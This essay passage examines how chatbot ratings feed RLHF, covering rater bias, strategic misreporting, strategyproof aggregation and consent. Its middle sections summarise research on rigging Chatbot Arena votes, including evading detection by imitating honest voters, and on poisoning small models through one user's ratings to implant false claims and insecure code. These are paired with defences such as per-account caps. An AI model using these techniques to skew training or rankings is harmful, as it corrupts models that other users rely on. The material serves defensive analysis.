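Informing people could make each rating more accurate but make the company's estimate from many ratings less accurate. Suppose a reply deserves 6 out of 10 (all these numbers are invented). Uninformed people give it 6.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Informed people take more care, so their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but they are also more generous and give it 7 on average. A single informed rating is typically off by 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for an uninformed one. With a thousand ratings, the average is off by 1.0 if people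 are informed and by 0.5 if they are not.

A chatbot reply rarely gets more than one rating, but a reward model in effect averages the ratings of many similar replies. For a company with millions of ratings, a bias that users share is therefore a bigger problem than carelessness.

The usual training records can't show whether feedback has become more accurate. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers typically have the prompts, the replies, the rater's choice and often the time, and standard methods treat disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. If a new notice shifted everyone's ratings in the same direction, these records might show the shift, but not whether it brought the ratings closer to what people really thought.

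### Knowing how a system reads feedback

In one laboratory experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience spent half an hour teaching a program to sort messages about hockey and baseball. Each message came from a discussion group about one of the two sports, so each had a right answer. Forty participants could see which words the program relied on and change how much each word counted. The other 37 saw no explanation and could only put messages into the right folder.

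The informed group's programs were more accurate, scoring 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for the uninformed group's. Each correction from the informed group also improved the program about twice as much as one from the uninformed group. But the informed group labelled only 47 messages on average, while the uninformed group labelled 182. When the researchers retrained the programs using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list, the uninformed group's programs scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87. The informed group also had better tools, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from understanding the program.

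Feedback about personal taste can't be checked against correct answers. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used a music recommender over five days. Half of them got an extra 15 minutes of teaching about how it chose songs, including how it decided that two artists were similar. This could help them see why a specific word such as "Merseybeat" steers the recommender better than "oldies".

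The people who were taught how the recommender worked understood it better than the others on both the first and last days, but they were no more satisfied with their playlists. People whose understanding grew most during the study were more likely to think their corrections had been worth the effort, but growth in understanding accounted for only 7% of the variation in those opinions. This also doesn't show that understanding caused the benefit, since people who were getting good results may have paid more attention. The study is better evidence that people can learn how a recommender works than that they correct it more accurately afterwards.

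People without the extra teaching didn't come to understand the recommender better by using it, but their average confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. People who have used a chatbot for years may likewise be confident but wrong about what their ratings do.

### Teaching people the algorithm's rule

Algorithms that train AI systems on people's ratings assume some rule by which people turn their opinions into ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would follow such a rule more closely if they learned it. Participants watched a vehicle take two short paths across a grid and chose between them. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

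Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On path A, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. On path B, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none.

| | Score so far | Moves still needed | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 8 | −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 |
| Path B | −3 | 2 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |

A person who judges by the score so far prefers A, while one who judges by the best possible final score prefers B. If an algorithm is designed on the assumption that people use the score so far, but they use the best possible final score, it will misinterpret a choice of B. It might infer that they dislike coins, when they chose B because it could lead to a higher final score.

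Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways to get people to follow one rule or the other. The table gives the share of choices that matched the rule, first for a comparison group and then for the group they tried to influence.

| | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the relevant figures for each path | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| People learned the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
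| People learned the rule, then judged a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Only the wording of the question changed | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The experiment in the first row had about 40 people in each group, and the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests in those smaller experiments treat several hundred choices as independent, although the same few people made them, so the results are less certain than they look.

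The people who learned a rule also answered a different question. The comparison group chose the path they preferred, while people taught the score-so-far rule chose the path with "the highest score so far". The target was the algorithm's rule, and people's answers can move closer to that rule while moving further from their own opinions. On a scale where 7 meant they always agreed with the rule, people taught the final score averaged 6.3. Those taught the score so far averaged 4.2, so many of them were following a rule they only partly agreed with.

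The algorithm didn't always learn better when people followed the rule they were taught more closely. When people learned the final-score rule, the algorithm more often found a nearly ideal way to play. When they learned the score-so-far rule for the same game, it did comparatively badly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a technical difficulty in learning from that rule. Teaching people how an algorithm interprets their choices seems safest when that interpretation is already close to what they mean.

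The choice between these two rules makes little difference when people judge a single chatbot reply, but it could matter for a coding assistant that does a long task in many steps. Chatbot users face a simpler version of the same problem, because they may not know what a rating applies to. Many users gave Meta's chatbot a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and training counted it as praise for the goodbye. If they had known that a heart applied to a single message, some might have put it on the reply that had helped them. That would have made their feedback more accurate without changing their opinions.

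### Knowing that feedback trains something

People can know that their feedback will be used without knowing how an algorithm interprets it. Knox, Glass and colleagues isolated the effect of knowing that feedback will be used in *How humans teach agents*, which studied a program that learned to play Tetris. Students watched each piece land and pressed one key for a good placement or another for a bad one. The program learned to predict these judgements and chose the placement with the highest predicted rating. Twenty-seven students knew they were teaching it, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording.

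The researchers' main expectation was that teachers would slack off once the program played reasonably well, and might need "to be fooled" into giving enough feedback. Other researchers thought teachers would pay closer attention. A well-taught Tetris program clears more lines, so the number of lines cleared can be used to judge the teaching. The researchers froze each student's program at several stages and had it play 20 games each time.

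The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs played about equally well. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on both measures, the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one. They concluded that "honesty is still the best policy", because telling people the truth had not made either measure worse.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With groups of this size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed effects as large as those in the ultimatum game. The program may also have worked well despite imperfect feedback. Still, there is good reason to expect little effect in Tetris, because people largely agree on which moves are bad and nobody gains by calling a bad move good.

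In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues programmed some agents to choose worse moves whenever the trainer's feedback decreased. This may have drawn more feedback from the more successful trainers, but across all trainers, the agents taught this way ended up playing worse. A company that judged a notice by how many ratings it produced could therefore count a harmful notice as a success.

### Knowing what the work is for

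Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested how stating a task's purpose affected 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers, who didn't know they were in an experiment. The task was to click the centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image. The researchers knew where the centres were, so they could measure accuracy to the pixel.

Some workers were told that they were helping cancer researchers and were thanked for it. Others were told only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group was told the same, and also that their work would not be kept. All three groups were paid the same, starting at 10 cents for the first image and falling to 2 cents.

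| | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

The last row counts each worker once. In an analysis that instead counts each image and adjusts for differences between American and Indian workers, knowing the purpose raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. Hearing that the work would be discarded lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, or between six and seven cells per image. The true loss may be larger, because more people in that group dropped out, and Chandler and Kapelner suspect that those who left would have done poor work.

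Workers therefore did more when they were told their work had a worthy purpose, but they weren't clearly more careful, and they became careless when they learned it was pointless. Telling users that their ratings matter might mainly affect those who now think nobody uses the ratings. Those users have little reason to choose carefully between thumbs up and thumbs down, but they also have little reason to rate at all, and unlike these workers they aren't paid to.

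Getting more feedback can also lower its quality. Accuracy was 14 points lower once workers had labelled more than ten images, although this may be because people who label that many tend to rush. The experiment gave workers an unusually appealing purpose, helping cancer researchers, and people may be less motivated when told "You are improving our product".

### Knowing who a bad rating hurts

Accuracy suffers most clearly when raters know that a low score will harm someone. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work and then rate them. Over six years, the share of workers receiving a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%, which made it much harder for employers to tell workers apart by their ratings.

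Star ratings may have risen because the work improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared them with the text of employers' reviews. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The text had become more positive, but much less so than the star ratings, and they estimate that over half of the increase in ratings was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

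The marketplace also began asking employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. This comes close to measuring a considered preference, since employers risked nothing by being frank. Private ratings fell over the period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost no employers gave a favourable private rating and a poor public one.

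After ten months, the marketplace began publishing averages of each worker's private ratings. It combined the ratings in batches, so workers generally couldn't tell who had given them a low rating and had little chance to retaliate. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the written reviews changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers were being kind and didn't want to hurt a stranger's prospects, even when nobody would know.

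Nobody can give more than five stars, so raters who show the same kindness end up giving good and mediocre work the same score. A thumbs-up leaves even less room to distinguish them, since it is already the highest rating a user can give. Kindness would do less damage if it raised every rating equally, because the best workers would still rank highest.

Usually nobody loses a job because a chatbot got a thumbs-down, so there is less reason to expect this kind of inflation, except perhaps among people who have grown attached to a companion character. The ratings mainly affect later users, who are harmed by undeserved praise. The woman rating her email about the boiler might be stricter if she thought of another tenant relying on the same advice. Concern for others raised the employers' ratings, but it could lower hers and make them more accurate.

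### Testing it on chatbot ratings

None of these experiments used chatbot ratings, and their results differ too much to predict what one general notice would do. A company could test this by showing randomly chosen groups of users different explanations beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One might explain which message a rating applies to, another that ratings help to train a model, and another that the model will answer other people's questions. A control group would see no explanation.

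OpenAI would need a measure of accurate feedback for each kind of conversation. For factual questions, it could check whether the replies that got a thumbs-up were correct. For personal advice, it could ask people a week later whether they stood by their rating, although this would miss mistakes they hadn't discovered. If 70% of ratings normally agreed with the facts, detecting a rise to 75% would take about 1,250 ratings per group, each from a different user, which OpenAI could collect quickly.

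A study of this question would also have to count the people who stopped rating. If an explanation led everyone who had mentioned their health or debts to stop, the remaining ratings might be more accurate on average but cover fewer of the conversations in which bad advice does the most harm.

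## Ratings given to steer the model for everyone

If the woman with the landlord gives a good draft a thumbs-down to get fewer exclamation marks, her rating could also affect people who like them. Whether she gains by exaggerating depends partly on how the company combines her rating with everyone else's.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three users want different amounts of warmth in a chatbot's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. One wants 0, another wants 0.4 and another wants 1. If the company asks them and takes the average, it gets

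$$\frac{0 + 0.4 + 1}{3} \approx 0.47$$

which is a little too warm for the middle user. If she reports 0.2 instead, the average is exactly 0.4 and she gets what she wants. The company now has a false record of her taste. If the other two users left, it would set the warmth to 0.2, which she never wanted.

Now suppose the company uses the median, the middle value when the reports are put in order. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 0.4. The user who wants 0 can't lower it, because any report below 0.4 leaves it unchanged and a report above 0.4 could only raise it. The user who wants 1 can't raise it for the same reason, and the middle user already has her favourite setting. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, as long as each person has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it.

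The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two users slightly prefer 0.4 and a third badly needs 1, the result is still 0.4.

Chatbot users usually choose between replies rather than name a setting, and training infers the strength of their preferences from how consistently they choose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in its model of standard RLHF, a rater always gains by overstating that strength. Suppose a rater mildly prefers warmth and would honestly pick the warmer reply 70% of the time. If she acts as though her preference were twice as strong, she picks it 84% of the time, and at three times the strength, 93%. Each increase moves the model closer to what she wants, so there is no best amount of exaggeration.

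### What strategyproof training would cost

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether RLHF could remove raters' incentive to misreport their preferences. In its model, each rater compares pairs of replies and wants the trained model to suit her own tastes, while the company wants the highest average benefit across raters. The paper shows that raters can manipulate two published methods for combining feedback from diverse raters.

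One of their examples has two raters and two possible replies. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth (these labels are invented, but the numbers below are theirs). Reply A has 0.5 of each, while reply B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth.

| | True value to detail lover | True value to warmth lover | True total | Total if detail lover claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
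| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters report honestly, training favours A. If the detail lover pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, training favours B. This gains her 0.25 but leaves the other rater worse off.

A single rater can do far more damage than this. In another example, she claims to strongly like a feature that nobody cares about, and training picks a reply that is almost worthless to everyone. The example depends on the honest raters having mild preferences, so that her claimed preference outweighs all of theirs combined. It is a worst case, and nobody has measured how close real feedback comes to it.

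Ruling out manipulation can also hurt raters as a group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case leave the group *k* times worse off than the best choice would. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If there are at least three possible winners and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof way to pick one is to let a fixed voter decide. Suppose the fixed voter values reply A at 1 and reply B at just under 1, while 99 others value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The method picks A, worth about 1 in total, although B would have been worth nearly 100.

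The median avoids this problem in the warmth example because everyone's wishes lie along a single line, which rules out most possible rankings. Kleine Buening and colleagues base their own method on the same idea. The method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature from the choices she makes. It then takes the median for each feature separately, allows cautiously for errors in the estimates, and trains the model on the result. A rater can still gain a little by misreporting, but the limit on her gain halves each time the number of comparisons per rater quadruples.

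The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- A rater's opinion of a reply is a weighted sum of known features.
- The company chooses the examples, not the rater.
- The model can change each feature independently, so that more warmth never means less detail.
- The raters are representative of the people the model will serve.

Chatbot ratings fit these assumptions badly, since users write their own prompts and nobody picks them to be representative. They also rate too rarely. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the limit on how far the method falls short of the best result is

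$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons each one makes. More raters shrink the left-hand term but enlarge the right-hand one. A company that went from 100 raters to 10,000 would need 10,000 times as many comparisons from each to keep the right-hand term the same. That might be feasible for a small panel of paid raters, but not for users who react to one message in a thousand.

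Other designs reward honest ratings. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight given to each worker's ratings over time, so that truthful workers gain more influence or money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that elicit honest opinions even when nobody can check them. Chatbot users aren't paid for their ratings, and someone who rates two replies a year has little influence to lose.

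### Users who try to improve a shared model

People can use ratings strategically to change a model and still rate honestly. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 experienced users of AI companion apps who had tried to correct discriminatory remarks by their companions. Nine had given low ratings, some with detailed reasons. Six had asked for a new reply or rewritten the reply themselves, for example as an apology. One user described the AI as "communal" and hoped that improvements by "good users" would benefit others. Another thought that a single low rating might do little but that several could help. These users wanted to change later replies, but their low ratings were also honest, because they disliked the replies they marked down.

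Fan and colleagues recorded only what participants perceived, so the interviews can't show whether any of this reached the shared model. One participant had made a companion kinder through long, gentle conversation, but it made discriminatory remarks again when they tried it from a new account, so the conversation had probably changed only their own companion. Another believed that rewriting replies taught the AI to be more polite, which may have been true only within that chat. These users worked hard to improve their companions without knowing which of their methods could affect other people's.

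When a company withdraws a model, users can no longer rate it, so some campaign in public. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The campaign to save it was still running in October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, without the training data or methods. In November OpenAI said it would retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes on 11 December. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks OpenAI to keep one of them as an option alongside the replacement.

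People who petition OpenAI can explain exactly what they want, and OpenAI can see that they are an organised group. If the same people instead agreed to give every reply from a new model a thumbs-down, OpenAI would see approval fall and might look for a fault in the replies.

Researchers call this second approach algorithmic collective action. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, define it as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a model. They study several groups acting at once, which is more realistic than assuming one united public. Users can also withhold their data in a "data strike". If a campaign improves a chatbot, everyone gets the improved version, including people who never rated anything. People who would benefit can therefore leave the work to others, a problem that *Crowding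 Out The Noise* (2025) traces to earlier research on collective action.

Coordinated ratings are also hard for a company to interpret, because many people with the same sincere complaint can look much like one person using many accounts.

### Votes on public leaderboards

The best evidence on how many dishonest ratings it takes to change a result comes from public leaderboards, because researchers can rerun them using real votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. The votes rank models and don't directly train them, but a high rank is valuable publicity.

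In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who voted only when a chosen model appeared. Their software could usually recognise the model despite its anonymity. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and about 206,000 prompts, because that model rarely appeared. Raising the lowest-placed model they studied by four places took only 381 votes.

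Votes on other models can also raise a model's ranking, since its position depends on its rivals' scores. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker who used every vote this way could improve a model's ranking with hundreds of votes.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) connect this weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule closely related to the leaderboard formula. Voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for each one ranked below them. A voter can therefore hurt her favourite's main rival by ranking that rival last, whatever she really thinks of them. Kiribati has used this rule in some elections, and researchers have documented such tactics working there. Nauru uses a variant that gives a voter's top choice one point, the next half a point, the next a third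 and so on, and the same tactics seem much less effective there.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of Nauru's rule on about 100,000 leaderboard votes, against an attacker who adds copies of other models to make a chosen model look better. The rule cut the chosen model's largest possible rise from 15 places to 8, but it didn't make the leaderboard harder to manipulate in general, since the average rise went up slightly, from 2.7 to 2.8.

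Honest votes can also distort a ranking. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added votes on Hungarian prompts, which it handled well. Every added vote copied a real person's judgement, so a check for dishonest votes would not have caught them. A leaderboard can prevent this by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. User feedback has the same problem when most of it comes from one kind of conversation, as with Meta's hearts.

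None of these experiments was run on a live leaderboard. In January 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate it, and the site had defences that the simulations left out. Changing the rankings on a larger leaderboard also takes more votes, but only in proportion to its size. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes among 100,000 could often raise a model by two or three places. If the proportion held, the same rise would take up to 100,000 dishonest votes on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes.

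### A few hostile ratings among many

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that many honest ratings don't always outweigh a few hostile ones in training. One ordinary user's prompts and ratings were enough to implant false claims, invented financial news and insecure coding habits in small open models. The models' general abilities barely changed, so a standard test would probably have missed the problem.

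The effect depended heavily on the type of question. When the models chose between two answers, the share of false answers about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. When the models wrote their own answers, 60% of code solutions were insecure, but invented facts rarely appeared. Even when hostile ratings made up half of a much larger dataset, invented facts appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues describe the results of a second training method as comparable, but their reported figures for it are much lower. They couldn't test the safeguards that commercial companies use, and they have contacted major providers about the weakness.

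The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because hostile ratings all push in one direction on a narrow subject, while most honest ratings concern something else and so don't cancel them out. If this also holds for commercial models, a company can't rely on its many honest users to outweigh hostile ones and has to limit how much any one person can contribute.

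### Whether secrecy protects the signal

Companies could use these findings to argue for saying little about how they use ratings. The middle user in the warmth example had to know the other two reports to work out that 0.2 was her best answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule".

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that hiding information helps. In their simulations, a statistical check could catch an attacker who favoured one model and otherwise voted at random, but not one who used the public ranking to imitate honest voters. When the researchers published a slightly altered ranking, an attacker who imitated it was detected. But the altered ranking also misled honest readers, and larger alterations misled them more.

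Keeping the general method secret is a much weaker defence. Under standard RLHF, a rater who wants warmer replies benefits from exaggerating that preference whatever other people report, so they don't need to know what others reported. One of the strategies Min and colleagues tested needed only the leaderboard's published scores. Hillel and colleagues used only prompts and rating buttons, which any user can see. An attacker can also rate some replies and watch whether the model changes. That is slow if the company updates its model every few months, but much faster with a coding assistant that it retrains every few hours.

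Secrecy harms honest users most. A vague help page leaves them less informed than attackers, who have good reason to read research papers and run tests. A user who wants her AI companion to stop insulting people will probably just press the rating button and hope it works.

Several defences work even if everyone knows about them. The simplest is to limit how many ratings count from each account. Suppose 1,000 honest users give one rating each and a hostile user gives 500, a third of the total. If the company counts at most five per account, the hostile share falls to 0.5%, and the attacker needs 100 accounts to get back to a third. Knowing the limit doesn't make those accounts any easier to get. A cap also stops the most active honest users from having too much influence.

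Huang and colleagues express the attacker's problem as a sum:

$$\text{cost} = \text{accounts} \times \text{price per account} + \text{actions} \times \text{price per action} + \text{preparation}$$

Verified logins make accounts more expensive for an attacker to obtain, and tests that separate people from bots do the same for each action. A rich attacker could still get past both by hiring real people, but they could make an attack cost more than it is worth.

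A company can also look for outliers, accounts whose ratings differ sharply from the usual pattern. Huang and colleagues tested a check that flagged an account as suspicious if fewer than 1% of honest users would produce a pattern so unusual. That would still flag about 10,000 of every million honest users, and those with uncommon tastes would be the most likely to lose influence. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead uses known differences in quality between models to weight each user's choices. Someone who often preferred the weaker model's replies would presumably count for less, though she might just like its style.

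Robust aggregation, such as taking a median, can work without being kept secret, because knowing the rule gives people little reason to misreport. But outlier checks need some secrecy, because an attacker who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it.

The researchers who found these weaknesses published them. Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about theirs in August 2024, several months before publishing, and worked with its developers on defences. Fleisig and colleagues argue that publishing simple attacks is better than waiting for dishonest people to use them privately. This argument is strongest when the operator has had time to respond and the paper includes defences, as both do.

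### Which details help whom

The details a company could publish differ greatly in who benefits from them.

| Detail | Value to an honest user | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Whether ratings train a shared model | High: she can decide whether to rate, and with whom in mind | Low: he can assume that they do |
| Whether a rating applies to one message or the whole chat | High: she can rate what she means to rate | Low |
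| That extra ratings from one account stop counting | Some: she needn't repeat herself | Some: he learns that he needs more accounts |
| The exact threshold for suspicious behaviour | Almost none | High: he can stay below it |
| Live totals for each topic, or the exact weight of each signal | Low | High: he can find where a few ratings would matter most |

It is harder to decide whether a company should tell a user that it has discarded her ratings. A user with unusual tastes would want to know, because she may be wasting her time and the check that filters ratings may be wrong about her. But an attacker could use that message to test which behaviour gets past the check. The company could instead wait some months and then publish the share of ratings it discards in each language or broad subject. Hungarian speakers, for example, could then see whether the company was discarding an unusually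 large share of their ratings, and an attacker would learn little about any particular account.

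## What users are owed and what a notice should say

A company can tell users a good deal about their ratings without helping attackers, and the law already requires it to tell them a little. Whether it owes them more depends partly on what one thinks a thumbs-up is. There are at least five views, and under each the company owes something different to the woman who approved the email to her landlord.

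### Ordinary product improvement

On one view, training on ratings is like a shop ordering more of what sells, which it does without asking customers for consent. On this view, a company should follow the law, publish its terms and offer an opt-out, and is otherwise free to improve its product.

The bioethicist Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, comes closest to defending this view, although the article is about experiments, not training. Meyer argues that responsible companies should test their products continuously, and that people fall for an "A/B illusion" when they find it more suspicious to give users one of two versions at random than to give everyone a single untested version. *Terracotta*, a paper about classroom research, similarly treats a teacher trying something new on a whole class as an uncontrolled experiment, with the same risk that the new method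 is worse. Meyer also worries about power, because without experiments, policies rest on the intuitions "of people who happen to become CEO of a company", as the argument is quoted in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*.

There is also a practical argument for training by default. Reward models learn more from a given number of ratings when the ratings come from many people, and fewer people would probably contribute if they had to opt in.

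Meyer's argument compares what happens to users with and without the experiment. Either way, they get some version of the product that nobody asked them about, so the experiment gives them little more to complain about. This reasoning covers a thumbs-up that a company only counts when comparing two models, but not training on the attached conversation. If the company hadn't trained on the woman's chat, she would have received the same draft email, and her rent arrears would have stayed out of the training data.

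This view also depends on a stronger opt-out than users have. Many users don't know that they can opt out, and at some companies, rating a single response allows the chat to be used for training even if the user has opted out.

### The comparison with research

People who take part in a scientific study usually get much more than an opt-out. Kane (2026) writes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that researchers seeking informed consent tell participants the study's aims, procedure, risks and benefits, and how they will protect participants' data. Participants can nearly always withdraw at any time. Kane takes this as a guide to what meaningful consent to AI might look like. For ratings, it would mean asking the woman specifically about training, in terms she could understand, before using her chat.

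Facebook's emotion experiment is the usual example of what goes wrong without proper notice. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people online. Those who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. According to *Emotional Contagion*, from the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics' two main complaints were that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had given the study a meaningful ethical review. The journal, PNAS, then published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which mentioned questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out.

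The measured effect was slight, so harm alone doesn't easily explain the anger. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* gives a philosophical account of the remaining complaint, setting out six problems that Stéphane Baele identified in development experiments. They include bad consequences, but also failing to respect people's autonomy by not seeking consent, and using people as means, which Kant forbade. On this view, a company can wrong the woman even if its model improves and nobody ever learns about her arrears.

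*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to distrust the public's reaction to such cases. In the first study, people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, others that the director would display them on posters, and others that the director would run an experiment, assigning patients at random to badges or posters. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

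The comments reveal more about consent. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of people who read about a randomised trial complained that those affected had not been asked or told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although nobody had been asked or told about the policy either.

Critics think much of this apparent aversion to experiments comes from adding together people's objections to each policy. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine giving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a trial of both, even if none of them dislikes trials. When they reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios to allow for this, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for each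 person's less acceptable policy. They also think people objected to the Facebook and OkCupid experiments because of what the companies did to users. OkCupid, a dating site, had misled people about how good a match they were.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered by having 1,955 people rate every option. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored lower than the policy each person liked less, though 37% of people ranked the experiment best and 44% ranked it worst. Another team replicated the original finding but mostly failed to get it with altered scenarios. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the team changed too many things at once to show why the results differed.

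If Meyer and colleagues are right that people are inconsistent, people could become consistent either by no longer demanding consent to experiments or by also demanding it for untested policies. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that demanding consent for untested policies is often reasonable. Their results are a good reason not to treat an outcry as proof of a wrong, but they don't settle whether a company needs permission to train on somebody's chat.

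Withdrawal is a more serious difficulty for the research model, because a company can delete a rating but can't easily remove what an AI model has already learned from it. Consent forms also don't guarantee understanding. Kane says that long, jargon-filled forms have left research participants poorly informed for years, and in the 2026 consent experiment most people agreed to AI training without reading how their choices would be used.

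### Silence for the sake of the data

People behave differently when they know that an AI is learning from them. Telling users about training could therefore distort data meant to show which replies they like when they aren't thinking about training. Someone who cares about the quality of that data might conclude that users should hear as little as possible.

According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists generally run field experiments without seeking consent, on people who don't know they are taking part. In an early example from Chicago in the 1920s, an investigator gave people in randomly chosen districts information about registering to vote and encouraged them to do so. If they had known that someone was studying turnout, they might have voted for that reason.

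Instead of staying silent, a company could test how a notice about ratings affects users. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a study of whether fact-checking makes American state legislators more truthful. Some legislators got a letter warning of the risk of exposure by fact-checkers, some got a letter saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and some got no letter. Including the second group let researchers separate the effect of the warning from the effect of knowing about the study. A company could likewise randomly assign users to see the full explanation, only "We study how people use these buttons", or nothing.

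Companies could also tell users afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests debriefing participants at the end of an experiment when advance disclosure might distort it. A company could hold a user's first ratings for a week, tell her what it planned to do with them and let her withdraw them before training began. But this would work only once, because unlike a study participant, she may go on rating ChatGPT's replies for years, and after the first debriefing she would know how the company uses her ratings.

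To keep the data natural, then, a company would have to stay silent about the training permanently. Its users would also have to never read its help pages, which mostly disclose the training already. Natural behaviour is useful mainly to the company, and that doesn't justify keeping users uninformed, just as a bank's interest in learning about its customers wouldn't justify opening their post.

### Consent on behalf of strangers

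The woman can agree to the use of her own chat, but not on behalf of the next tenant, who will get advice from a model that her thumbs-up helped train. Ouyang and colleagues similarly acknowledged that the contractors whose rankings they used did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by their models.

If ratings shape what other people receive, a company also owes something to people who never rate anything. They could reasonably expect it to publish what its training rewards, say roughly whose reactions influence it, and check the result for harm. Even full consent from every rater would not meet these expectations.

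Opt-outs can even make their position worse. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 30% of users prefer frank replies and 70% prefer warm ones. If half of the first group opt out of training and only a tenth of the second, the share of the remaining raters who like frankness is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 19\%$$

Everyone then gets a warmer model, including the people who opted out. They made a reasonable choice about privacy but unintentionally gave up some influence over the product.

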